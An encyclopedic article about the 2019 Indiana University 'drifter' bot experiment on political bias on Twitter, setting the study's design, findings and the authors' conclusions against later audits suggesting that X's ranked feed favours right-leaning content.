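# The "drifter" experiment: neutral bots and the question of political bias on Twitter

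## The dispute over Twitter's political bias and how the experiment was built

The drifter experiment was a study of political bias on Twitter, which changed owner in October 2022 and was renamed X in 2023. Between 10 July and 1 December 2019, a group led by the computer scientist Filippo Menczer at Indiana University ran fifteen automated accounts, called drifters, that chose their actions at random and could not understand what they read. All fifteen followed the same rules and differed only in the accounts they started from. Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) reported a net pull to the political right in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, and attributed it to Twitter's users and their networks, not to its news feed.

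### The charge of liberal bias and Section 230

When the drifters went online, the usual accusation in American politics was that Twitter favored liberals. Indiana University's own account of the study describes a widespread belief that platforms such as Twitter deliberately promote liberals and hold back other political views.

The accusation mattered legally because of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 and which shields platforms from most suits over what their users post. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes two protections. First, a court may not treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of what someone else wrote, so a person defamed in a tweet can sue its author but generally not Twitter. Second, a platform is not liable for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable. Some reform bills would weaken the protection for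 hosting posts, to make platforms take down more harmful material. Others would weaken the protection for restricting posts, to make platforms leave up more lawful material, and some of those would protect a platform only if its restrictions are neutral between viewpoints.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill on political neutrality on 19 June 2019, three weeks before the drifters started. According to his office's *Senator Hawley Introduces Legislation to Amend Section 230 Immunity for Big Tech* (2019), a large platform would lose its immunity unless an external audit proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its algorithms and content removal were politically neutral. The Federal Trade Commission could certify a company only by a supermajority vote, and the company would have to reapply every two years. On 11 July, the day after the drifters' launch, President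 Donald Trump praised the bill at a White House summit on social media. Hawley told the audience that Google, Facebook and Twitter "have to quit discriminating against conservatives" if they wanted to keep their special deal, according to his office's *President Trump Praises Sen. Hawley's "Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act"* (2019). Newcomb (2019), in *Attendee of President Trump's Social Media Complaint Fest Speaks Out*, pointed out that Trump, who then had 61.9 million Twitter followers, had yet to prove any bias.

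In May 2020 the Trump administration, in *Executive Order 13925* (2020), accused Twitter of placing warning labels on tweets in a way that "clearly reflects political bias" and directed federal agencies to seek a narrower reading of Section 230. It also cited more than 16,000 complaints about online censorship that the White House had received within weeks of opening a reporting tool in May 2019. These complaints suggest that many people believed the charge, but they are poor evidence of bias because they don't show how often the platforms acted against liberals for the same conduct.

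Menczer's group connected its experiment to this argument in the preprint of *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*. Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2020) wrote there that the push to revoke Section 230 rests on claims that platforms censor political speech, and that "Our findings do not support such claims." In the journal version they dropped Section 230 and wrote only that their results could help inform the debate over regulation. The softer wording fits the evidence better, because censorship is mostly a matter of removed posts, labels and suspended accounts, which the experiment did not test. The statute remains contested. In August 2026 a federal appeals panel ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to grant it immunity. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling makes early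 dismissal of such suits harder.

### Where a political tilt can come from

The charge of bias combines several things that can happen separately. If a user's home timeline (the stream of posts Twitter shows them, also called the news feed) leans to the right, the user may have chosen to follow conservatives. Other users may be responsible, if conservatives follow back more readily, post more, or run more automated accounts that promote their material. Twitter's ranking algorithm may place conservative posts above liberal ones from the same friends, which is Twitter's term for the accounts a user follows. Its suggestions of whom to follow may lead users towards conservative accounts. Twitter may also treat liberals more harshly when it removes or demotes posts and suspends accounts.

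Platform bias is a tilt produced by the company's own ranking, recommendations and enforcement. A network effect, in the sense used here, is a tilt that arises from whom an account follows, who follows it and what all of them post. The two are not fully separable, because a recommendation system that proposes friends of friends passes on patterns that users have already made. Enforcement can also tilt a platform without any political intent. Chen and colleagues note that if Twitter removes unreliable sources and fake accounts, and these happen to be mostly partisan, it pushes users towards the center. They call the combination of platform bias and network effects "ecosystem bias", and most of what they measured is this combined effect. They tried to isolate the platform's share only for the selection of posts in the feed.

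### Accounts without opinions

The more obvious study, comparing what real liberals and real conservatives see, could not separate Twitter's influence from users' own choices. Age, gender, race, ideology and income may each shape whom people follow and what they share. If conservative users saw more misinformation, an observer could not tell whether Twitter had led them to it or whether they had gone looking for it.

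A drifter rules out the user's own choices as an explanation for any political bias the experiment finds. It cannot distinguish a liberal post from a conservative one, so it cannot prefer either. Any conservative article it shares is therefore a result to measure rather than a leaning the researchers built in. Chen and colleagues concede that they designed the behavior to be neutral, "not necessarily realistic", since people do not choose posts at random as drifters do. The drifters can indicate the direction of political influence on Twitter in 2019, but they are a weak guide to how strongly it would have affected a person with opinions.

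The researchers varied the initial friend, the news account that a drifter followed first. They divided the drifters into five groups of three, each with a different initial friend. The Left group started from *The Nation* and the Right group from *Breitbart News*. Between them, the Center-Left group started from *The Washington Post*, the Center group from *USA Today* and the Center-Right group from *The Wall Street Journal*. Each drifter then followed five random English-speaking friends and five random English-speaking followers of its initial friend, for a total of eleven accounts. The researchers drew these accounts separately for each drifter, so even drifters in the same group did not start with identical lists.

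The group took the political labels from AllSides, a website that rates the leanings of news outlets, and chose sources that were popular on Twitter. In the supplement to the preprint, Chen and colleagues report what share of active accounts with a matching political leaning followed each source. The share was 61% for *Breitbart News*, where the Right drifters started, and 20% for *The Nation*, where the Left drifters started. It was 43% for *The Washington Post*, 22% for *The Wall Street Journal* and 14% for *USA Today*. The groups therefore differed in how popular their first source was with its own side, as well as in political position, which was the intended difference.

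### One activation, step by step

Each drifter waited a random interval between actions. The researchers drew the intervals from a power-law distribution, P(Δt) ~ Δt^(−0.9), which gives many short gaps and a few long ones, similar to the way people use social media in bursts. They capped the gaps at seven hours, kept the drifters inactive between midnight and 7 a.m., and scaled the intervals to give an average of 20 to 30 actions a day. By 14 November 2019, the drifters had averaged 3,345 actions each, or about 26 a day.

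At each activation, the program randomly picked an action, then a source for that action, then an item from that source. Chen and colleagues inferred the probabilities from a random sample of Twitter users.

| Action | Probability | Sources, with their probability once the program has picked the action |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.35 | Home timeline 0.6; tweets liked by friends 0.3; trends 0.1 |
| Follow | 0.25 | Friends of friends 0.5; authors in the home timeline 0.2; authors of tweets liked by friends 0.2; followers 0.1 |
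| Tweet | 0.15 | Home timeline 0.4; random quotes 0.3; trends 0.3 |
| Retweet | 0.10 | Home timeline 0.6; tweets liked by friends 0.3; trends 0.1 |
| Unfollow | 0.10 | Friends 1.0 |
| Reply | 0.05 | Tweets that mention the drifter 1.0 |

"Home timeline" means the latest fifteen tweets in a drifter's timeline. For "trends", the program picked three trending US topics at random and fetched the top five tweets on each in Twitter's default order, so the platform's ranking slightly influenced the drifters' behavior. For "tweets liked by friends", it picked up to ten friends who had posted in the latest fifteen timeline tweets and collected the last three tweets each had liked. To tweet from its timeline, a drifter posted a stock phrase such as "Wow!" followed by a link to an existing tweet. The drifters used a chatbot library to generate replies.

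The program draws "follow" and then "friends of friends" with a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, or about three attempts a day at 20 to 30 daily actions. It then picks three of the drifter's friends at random, fetches up to 5,000 of the latest friends of each, and removes the accounts that the drifter already follows. It draws the new friend from the combined list. An account that all three friends follow appears on the list three times, so it is three times as likely to be drawn as an account that only one of them follows.

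This rule imitates Twitter's own suggestions, which the researchers could not use directly because of the limits of the API, the interface through which programs read from and post to Twitter. The rule has no political criteria, but when a drifter's friends tend to follow the same accounts, it pulls the drifter further into their circle. This pull would be stronger in whichever political camp has the tighter network. Some of the network effect in the results therefore depends on the researchers' imitation of Twitter's suggestions.

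The program then checks two limits, which the researchers added so that the drifters would not behave like spam accounts. A drifter may follow a new account only while it has fewer friends than its number of followers plus 113. It may unfollow only if it has at least 50 friends. If one action fails its check, the program performs the other. Both cannot fail at once, because a drifter that has reached the upper limit has at least 113 friends, more than the 50 it needs to unfollow. In the early days, when a drifter had eleven friends, every "unfollow" became a "follow", which raised the chance of a follow from 0.25 to 0.35.

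By mid-November the drifters were at or near the upper limit on friends, which was their number of followers plus 113. The Center drifters averaged 37 followers and 150 friends, exactly at the limit, and the averages of the other four groups were within four friends of it. From then on a drifter could follow another account only after it had dropped one or gained a follower. A group that attracted more followers could therefore follow more accounts, so the two counts are not independent measurements.

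The program was more likely to unfollow accounts it had followed longer, but it could never unfollow the initial friend. A drifter that started with *Breitbart News* or *The Nation* therefore followed that account for the whole five months.

The probabilities in the table also create a feedback loop. Multiplying them shows that 38% of activations take their item directly from the home timeline, and another 18.5% draw on likes by friends who have just appeared there. The timeline therefore influences whom the drifter follows, which in turn determines what appears there the next day. A small early lean can grow without anyone at Twitter or on the research team intending it.

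The group's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) has published the drifter program in a public code repository, *DrifterBot*, so other researchers can check that the program's rules contain no political preference.

### Why only fifteen

The people the drifters followed, retweeted and answered had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Indiana University's ethics board approved the protocol and waived informed consent. To avoid impersonating anyone, the researchers named the accounts after fictional robots, put robot pictures and random quotations in their profiles, and sent no direct messages.

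The number of accounts was also an ethical choice. Drifters share posts without understanding them, so they will sometimes share falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a large fleet could spread misinformation, reinforce echo chambers (dense circles of like-minded accounts) and amplify malicious users. They settled on fifteen accounts as a trade-off between that harm and the need for statistically significant results. Three accounts per group is a small sample for some of the comparisons, and the Right group shrank further towards the end. Twitter temporarily suspended two of its drifters in mid-November, and the team neglected to reactivate them until the experiment was over.

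### Alignment scores and the feed test

To track the drifters' politics, the researchers gave posts and accounts an alignment score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), which they computed in two independent ways.

One measure of a tweet's political leaning is the score of the news site it links to. The scores come from an existing dataset of some 19,000 sites, each rated by how Twitter accounts that belong to registered US voters share it. Because the score describes a site's usual audience, a liberal's tweet that links to a *Breitbart News* article to attack it still counts as conservative.

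The other method uses hashtags, the keywords that label users' posts. The researchers ran political tweets from the 2018 midterm elections through word2vec, an algorithm that represents words as points in space, with words that appear in similar contexts close together. They dropped hashtags that appeared fewer than five times, which left 54,533. Then they drew a line from #voteblue to #votered and measured where each remaining hashtag falls along it.

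Neither scale has a natural center, so the researchers used *USA Today*'s score as zero. Its 200 most recent tweets in early June scored 0.058 by links and −0.246 by hashtags, and the researchers subtracted each value from all other scores on that scale. A hashtag exactly midway between #voteblue and #votered therefore scores +0.246, on the conservative side. When a drifter is said to have moved "toward the center," it moved toward *USA Today*'s score, and choosing a different outlet would shift every curve up or down.

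The test of the news feed does not depend on that choice. Each day the researchers computed s_h, the average score of the 50 most recent tweets in a drifter's home timeline, and s_f, the average score of 500 tweets by its friends. They measured bias in the feed as the difference, s_h − s_f. If the friends' tweets average −0.30 and the timeline averages −0.20, the difference is +0.10, which means the timeline was more conservative than the friends' tweets overall. A negative difference means it was more liberal, and a difference near zero means the feed added little or no bias. Both averages contain the same *USA Today* correction, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

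The logic is sound as long as the 50 tweets are the ones a person would have seen. The researchers collected them through the API, which did not give access to Twitter's recommendation algorithm, and they acknowledge that a user might have seen different posts.

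## The authors' view: users and their networks, not the news feed, produce the bias

All fifteen drifters ran the same program, so Chen and colleagues attribute the differences that grew between the groups to the accounts the drifters met and the ways Twitter connected them. They use the feed test to argue that Twitter's selection of posts added little. They think the rightward pull came mainly from users. Conservative accounts in 2019 formed denser communities than liberal ones, and a newcomer without opinions who started near such a community ended up inside it.

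### Followers and tight networks

By 14 November 2019, the Right drifters had on average twice as many followers as the Left drifters and five times as many as the Center drifters. Chen and colleagues list each drifter's follower count in their supplement.

| Group | Followers of its three drifters | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 53, 118, 124 | 98 |
| Center-Left | 24, 73, 150 | 82 |
| Center | 34, 38, 38 | 37 |
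| Center-Right | 87, 164, 177 | 143 |
| Right | 145, 211, 225 | 194 |

The groups overlap. One Center-Left drifter had 150 followers, more than the least followed Right drifter.

When Chen and colleagues pooled each group's daily follower gains, about 380 observations per group, the Right drifters grew faster than the Left ones, and both grew faster than the Center. The p-value, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance if the groups did not really differ, was below 0.001 for each comparison. The researchers also calculated one growth rate per drifter, which gave three rates per group. The Right drifters still outgrew the Center drifters (p = 0.006), but the difference between Right and Left narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.060). The evidence that partisanship attracted followers is therefore stronger when the Right is compared with the Center than when it is compared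 with the Left.

A drifter's follower count had almost no correlation (0.05) with its initial friend's total followers, so the team found no sign that drifters simply inherited that friend's fame. The correlation with the initial friend's popularity on its own political side was 0.52. Chen and colleagues call this popularity a confounding factor, but it also fits their explanation, since a news source that many conservatives follow leads a newcomer to accounts that are already connected to each other. Partisan drifters, especially conservative ones, also had more overlap between the accounts they followed and the accounts that followed them, which suggests that users on the right were more likely to follow back.

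To measure how closely knit each drifter's network was, the team sampled 100 of its recent friends and followers and checked every pair for a link in either direction. Density is the share of pairs that are linked. A sample of 100 accounts contains 4,950 pairs, so 495 linked pairs would give a density of 0.1. Transitivity, a measure of clustering, is the share of possible triangles that are complete, and it is high when a drifter's friends and followers also follow each other.

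The networks around Right drifters were denser than those around Center drifters (p = 0.001) and Left drifters (p = 0.019), and they were also more clustered. Left drifters had more clustered networks than Center drifters, but the difference in density between these two groups fell just short of significance.

A network with more links will contain more triangles even if people link at random. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each network with 30 shuffled versions in which every account kept its number of links. After this adjustment, the Right networks were still more clustered than the Center ones, but the difference between Right and Left disappeared (p = 0.579). Conservatives around the drifters had more connections to one another than liberals did, and this alone accounts for the difference in clustering between the two groups.

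### Bots and low-credibility links

The team rated the drifters' friends and followers with Botometer, its own machine-learning tool, which scores each account from zero to one on how automated it appears. Friends matter more than followers because users see their friends' posts. The accounts that Right and Left drifters followed looked more automated than those that Center drifters followed (p < 0.001 for both). The gap between Right and Left was slight (p = 0.020).

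These scores indicate likely automation but do not establish who ran an account or why. Carefully run bots may also score low. The researchers tuned the timing of the drifters' actions to keep their Botometer scores low, and others could have done the same.

The difference between the groups was much clearer for misinformation. Almost 15% of the links in Right drifters' home timelines led to one of the 570 low-credibility sources on the study's list. The share was smaller in every other group, including the Center-Right drifters (p = 0.007). The Right drifters followed *Breitbart News* throughout the study, but this did not directly inflate the figure, because Chen and colleagues did not count the site as low-credibility, although it appears on some researchers' lists of hyperpartisan sites. The pattern also held when they measured the total number of low-credibility links or their share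 of all tweets.

A reader in a MetaFilter discussion, *Probing political bias on Twitter with drifter bots* (2022), passed on the objection that such lists have a centrist bias because whatever supports the status quo counts as credible. The objection has some force, since a site could be listed for being "extreme Left" or "extreme Right" as well as for publishing falsehoods. But a purely centrist list would include sites from both ends of the spectrum, and the Left drifters saw far fewer of these links than the Right drifters did. The objection could explain that gap only if the standards for listing a site were also stricter for the right than for the left.

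Chen and colleagues think their result changes how to read earlier research, which found that conservatives engage more with misinformation on social media. The drifters had no psychology, yet those that started on the right received the most low-credibility links. The researchers conclude that individual traits, such as conservatives' psychology, are not needed to explain the exposure. This is perhaps their best argument, but it leaves open how much such traits add to exposure for real people, whose choices also built the networks that the drifters joined.

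### The meaning of "drawn toward the political Right"

Chen and colleagues write that the drifters were "drawn toward the political Right", which describes the net difference between how two groups moved. Drifters that started from left-leaning sources moved toward the center, both in what they saw and in what they posted, but as a group they did not turn conservative. Drifters that started from right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side.

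Suppose, for illustration, that one account starts at an alignment score of −0.4 and another at +0.4. If the first moves to −0.2 and the second stays where it is, their average rises from zero to +0.1, although neither has crossed the center. The Left drifters' movement is the less surprising result, because an account that follows people at random will probably lose some of its initial political leaning. The Right drifters followed people by the same random rules, but their leaning did not weaken. The density of the conservative communities is the obvious candidate for a network explanation of this difference.

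It is less clear how far the Right drifters moved. Chen and colleagues write in their results that these accounts stayed conservative, but in their discussion they write that the accounts produced "increasingly partisan content". Staying conservative is enough to explain the net pull. Increasingly partisan content would mean that the accounts became more extreme, and the authors suggest that such feedback loops may lead to radicalization. They did not test this, and could not have shown it with bots, which have no beliefs.

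The averages also hide two exceptions. One Center-Left drifter became connected to many conservative accounts and shifted to the right. One Center-Right drifter followed CNN, which the authors class as left-leaning, and ended up among mostly liberal accounts. Both cases fit the view that the surrounding network sets the direction, since all the drifters ran the same program and a single random follow seems to have redirected one of them. They also weaken any claim that the initial friend decides the outcome, since each exception was one of only three drifters in its group.

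### Ten comparisons of the news feed

A biased feed could also have steered the drifters, so these outcomes don't distinguish the influence of users from that of the platform. The feed test addresses this by comparing a drifter's home timeline with its friends' tweets. Chen and colleagues ran it for five groups with two kinds of score, giving ten comparisons of roughly 350 to 390 daily observations each.

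They report the size of each difference as Cohen's d, which here is the average daily difference divided by the standard deviation of the daily differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, "left" means the timeline was more liberal than the friends' tweets, and "right" means it was more conservative.

| Group | Hashtag scores | Link scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.30, left | 0.21, right |
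| Center-Left | 0.13, right | 0.12, left |
| Center | 0.09, right | 0.76, left |
| Center-Right | 0.24, right | 0.21, left |
| Right | 0.56, left | 0.26, left |

Nine of the ten differences are statistically significant at the 0.05 level, all but the Center group by hashtags (p = 0.073). With so many observations, however, even a small difference can reach significance, so Chen and colleagues looked instead at how large the differences were and whether the two measures agreed. Eight of the ten values are 0.30 or below. In four of the five groups, the same timelines look slightly too liberal by one measure and slightly too conservative by the other. Chen and colleagues therefore report no "strong or consistent" evidence of political bias in the feed.

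The two largest values both point left. For the Center drifters, the link scores show a fairly large liberal tilt, but the hashtag scores do not confirm it. For the Right drifters, both scores show the timeline to the left of the friends' tweets, and the authors acknowledge that this suggests "a weak bias of the news feed". This is the only group in which the two measures agree, so it is the best candidate for a real effect.

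Even so, a leftward tilt in the feed cannot explain why the drifters were pulled to the right. Any effect it had on the Right drifters would have worked against that result. This supports the authors' argument about the net pull, but it doesn't rule out that Twitter favored liberals.

The sizes also depended on how the team scored links. It first used ratings for 500 news sites and later switched to a set of about 19,000. In an earlier version of the preprint, which used different link ratings from the final one, Chen and colleagues reported values of 0.99 to the right for the Left drifters and 0.94 to the left for the Right drifters. Both are large by the usual convention and would mean that the feed moderated partisan accounts. In the final version these values fell to 0.21 and 0.26, while the value for the Center drifters rose from 0.31 to 0.76. The direction stayed the same in all five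 groups, but the changes in size are a reason for caution about the word "strong" in either sense.

### How users could produce the tilt

Since the feed appeared close to neutral, Chen and colleagues attribute the pull to feedback within partisan communities. In a dense community like the one around *Breitbart News*, the friends of friends whom a Right drifter followed often belonged to the same circle. More of them also followed back, which let the drifter follow more accounts. Liking and retweeting the community's posts made the drifter look like a member and could attract more followers of the same kind. The other drifters' networks were less dense and less partisan, so moderate accounts and posts were more likely to enter them.

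Chen and colleagues also suggest that bots may help explain the misinformation in the Right drifters' timelines. Those drifters followed many bot-like accounts, and earlier research by members of the group had found that bots amplify low-credibility news. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't compare timelines with and without the bots' posts. The Left drifters also followed more bot-like accounts than the Center drifters, yet saw much less low-credibility material than the Right drifters, so bots are unlikely to be the full explanation.

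The authors conclude from this that "neutral algorithms do not necessarily yield neutral outcomes", their most general claim. A feed that simply shows what friends post will also reproduce any imbalance among them. If conservatives are better connected and follow back more often, a neutral feed will give them more reach. A platform could therefore be politically tilted even if the company wrote no political preference into its software.

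Chen and colleagues give enforcement against unreliable sources as an example of an unintended political influence by Twitter. Such enforcement would have weakened the rightward pull in 2019 rather than caused it, since the Right drifters saw the most material from those sources. But this is an argument about what enforcement might do. Chen and colleagues state that they could not evaluate Twitter's personalized ranking, friend recommendations, suspensions or advertisements. They reach their explanation partly by elimination, and they eliminated only one of the platform's possible influences, the news feed, in the form they could observe through the API.

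### From preprint to public debate

The paper first appeared in May 2020 as a preprint titled *Neutral Bots Reveal Political Bias on Social Media*. The final version replaced "reveal" with "probe" and narrowed the claim about the feed. In an early version, Chen and colleagues wrote that the difference between timeline and friends could measure "any political bias in Twitter's ranking algorithm". In the journal, they wrote of "potential political bias in Twitter's news feed" and listed personalized ranking among the things they could not assess. The later wording is more accurate, given the limits of the API. A January 2022 correction (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2022, *Publisher Correction*) changed only the reference list.

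Menczer's laboratory at Indiana University described the findings less carefully on its website. It announced "strong evidence of political bias on Twitter" and said the bias was conservative and came from user interactions and abuse "rather than platform algorithms". The experiment supports a conclusion only about how recent posts were selected, but "platform algorithms" also include ranking and recommendations, which the paper explicitly leaves out.

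In the press release from Indiana University, Menczer said, "We found no evidence of intentional interference by the platform." He said the main finding was that what users see depends on the political leaning of their earliest connections, and that users' "use, and abuse" of Twitter could explain the bias. His co-author Diogo Pacheco hoped the study would make people more aware of the biases in their online connections and of their exposure to influence campaigns. He added that users who want to avoid echo chambers must make an extra effort to moderate what they read and whom they follow. This advice follows from the authors' explanation, since users can partly correct a bias that arises in their network by changing their connections.

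The science news site Phys.org reprinted the release on 27 September 2021 under the headline *Political bias on social media emerges from users, not platform*. The headline generalized a result about one mechanism to the whole platform.

The study returned to the news in 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter. On 9 May Musk tweeted that Twitter had a "strong left wing bias", and a day later he told a *Financial Times* conference that its location in the San Francisco Bay Area gave it a strong left bias. KCBS Radio's *What research shows Elon Musk gets wrong about Twitter political bias* (2022) cited the drifter experiment among several studies as evidence that no such bias exists. The experiment is at best partial evidence against Musk's claim, because he was talking about the company and Chen and colleagues measured what accounts encountered on its service. Twitter's users could have pulled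 newcomers to the right even if its staff leaned left.

Menczer (2022) joined the debate on a different point, arguing in *Elon Musk is wrong* that Twitter's content rules help protect free speech from bots and other manipulation. He first wrote the essay for The Conversation after Twitter accepted Musk's bid, and an updated version appeared on 29 October, two days after the sale closed.

The paper by Chen and colleagues has had a moderate, continuing readership among researchers. By August 2026, the citation database Scopus listed 83 publications citing it.

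## The opposing view: the platform's ranking and moderation produce the bias

Critics accuse Twitter of political bias in both directions. They say its ranking algorithm shows conservative posts to more people than a chronological feed would, and that before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, its moderators removed and hid conservatives more readily than liberals. Both charges could be true, because moderation determines which accounts and posts stay on the site and ranking determines how many people see them. Only the ranking charge could help explain why the drifters were pulled to the right.

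### Twitter's own experiment

Twitter itself produced the first large-scale evidence that ranking favors the right. When it introduced the ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological feed as a control group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with 4% of the other users, who had the ranked feed. Over the whole study, the control group contained 11.6 million users and the ranked group 46.5 million, according to The Conversation.

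The researchers counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Amplification measures how much more likely users with ranked feeds were to see a group's tweets than users without ranked feeds. At 0%, the tweets reach the same share of both sets of users, and at 100%, they reach twice the share of users with ranked feeds.

The data cover 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries from 1 April to 15 August 2020, starting four months after the drifters stopped. In the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Japan, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. There was no significant difference in Germany. The effect was strongest in Canada, where ranking increased the Liberals' reach by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%. In the United Kingdom the increases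 were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, so the algorithm wasn't simply amplifying extremism.

When the researchers looked at politicians one by one, they found no significant link between amplification and party membership. A party can have an advantage that its individual members lack because each reader counts only once toward the party's reach. If ranking shows ten liberals to the same extra readers and ten conservatives to different extra readers, each politician may gain equally while the conservatives' combined audience grows more. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ranking gave the right a larger total audience in 2020, but not that it gave a typical conservative politician an advantage over a typical liberal one.

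Ranking also influenced the control group indirectly, since those users saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared. Huszár and colleagues expected this to shrink the measured differences, so the true effects may have been larger.

In its 2021 statement on the results, Twitter said it had identified what was happening but not why, which was "a significantly more difficult question to answer". It distinguished between a preference caused by how the algorithm is built and one caused by how people interact with it, and called for further analysis. Twitter had an obvious interest in not finding a preference in its own code, but its experiment couldn't separate the two causes.

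### Ranked feeds under Musk

Outside researchers have since made their own comparisons. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues asked American users in the summer of 2023 to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their ranked and chronological feeds (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The table gives the share of each kind of post.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
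|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers estimated that ranking raised the share of conservative posts by about 20% and the share of liberal posts by about 3%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds. The conservative share also rose for Democrats, from 5.4% of the political posts they saw in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked one.

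A larger test with artificial users found a similar tilt the following year. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. The language model GPT-4o controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, which combined demographic traits with a political outlook. Unlike the drifters, these agents read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. Every account visited both the ranked and the chronological feed four times a day.

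Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed and were 23.3% more common in the ranked feed (95% confidence interval 15.8% to 31.9%), an increase of about 3.5 percentage points. Left-leaning posts were 6.1% less common in the ranked feed, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

The gain for the right was similar for left-leaning agents (22.3%) and right-leaning ones (24.5%). For right-leaning agents, however, the ranked feed also contained 17.0% fewer left-leaning posts. An algorithm that only gave people more of what they agreed with would have treated the two sides symmetrically. The audit is therefore strong evidence of a tilt in X's feed at that time, but the period was unusual because it began on the day of Donald Trump's election victory. All the accounts were also new, and GPT-4o's tendencies may have influenced what the algorithm learned about them.

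In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) examined what X recommends before it has any data on a user's politics. Between 2 October and 19 November 2024, they ran a sock-puppet audit with 120 accounts in four groups of 30. One group followed nobody, and the other three followed left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced sets of politicians and news outlets. The accounts never liked or replied to posts, and they collected 9.79 million posts from their ranked feeds.

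For the accounts that followed nobody, the researchers took the 20 users whom X showed most often and gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed. Right-leaning users received 30.2% of the exposure among these 20, and left-leaning users received 12.9%. The gap was smaller among the top 100, at 31.4% to 20.8%. Accounts that followed a balanced mix of users saw a roughly even mix, and partisan accounts saw mostly their own side.

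The default rightward tilt seems to weaken once a user follows accounts on both sides, which fits the emphasis Menczer's group places on early connections. But a newcomer to X in late 2024 could see a rightward tilt before following anyone, as the accounts that followed nobody did. X's default settings and the popular topics of an election season may explain some of that tilt.

### Effects on opinions and on networks

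Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether the feed changes what people think. They randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed beforehand.

Switching those people to the ranked feed moved several of their opinions to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, a small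 effect. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching people in the other direction, from the ranked to the chronological feed, had no detectable effect on their politics. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because ranking changes whom people follow. Among users switched from the chronological to the ranked feed whose accounts the team could check, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end of the experiment, against 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Much of the difference came from conservative activists. Users who turned ranking off kept following the accounts they had already found. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in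 ways the researchers could not measure.

The most serious challenge to an explanation based on users and their networks is that ranking can influence users' choices. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people whom the experiment had moved to the ranked feed than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who examined only these chronological feeds would find a rightward tilt and attribute it to the users' own choices, although ranking had led to those choices. The conservative communities that the drifters met in 2019 had developed during three years of ranked feeds. Ranking may have helped build them, but an experiment from 2023 can't establish that it did.

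### Why the algorithm favors the right

Some critics suspect a deliberate preference. Jacobin's *Why Is X Showing Me Ben Shapiro Posts?* (2024) states that the algorithm "has been slanted against the Left for years", and asks whether Musk is promoting conservatives or liberals are leaving. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology, with Mark Andrejevic, found a sudden change after 13 July 2024, when Musk endorsed Trump following the attempt on Trump's life. Graham reports that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and retweets by 238%, far more than for other accounts, and that right-leaning accounts gained visibility over progressive ones. The timing is suspicious, but an assassination attempt and an endorsement by one of the world's most famous businessmen would also attract real attention, and it is impossible to tell from view and retweet counts whether that or a change in the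 code caused the increase.

The more common explanation is that the algorithm predicts engagement, such as likes and replies, and conservative accounts happened to post more of what it rewards. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with feeds from February 2023, about three and a half months after Musk's purchase. The data came from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025), which had found that ranking amplified anger and hostility towards political opponents. Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 saw each account in each feed.

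Right-leaning accounts gained exposure in the ranked feed and left-leaning accounts lost it, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Musk's account gained the most, appearing in 94 people's chronological feeds and 179 people's ranked feeds. The accounts that lost the most included *The Onion*, the Associated Press and *The New York Times*.

The researchers then compared 2,667 accounts while holding constant their number of followers, verification status, posting style and contact with Musk. Right-leaning accounts no longer had a significant gain in exposure (p = 0.92). Accounts that posted more agitating material gained exposure, and those that Musk had answered or retweeted reached an average of 1.5 more of the 376 people. Both were more common among right-leaning accounts. About 30% of their posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts, and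 Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected by chance.

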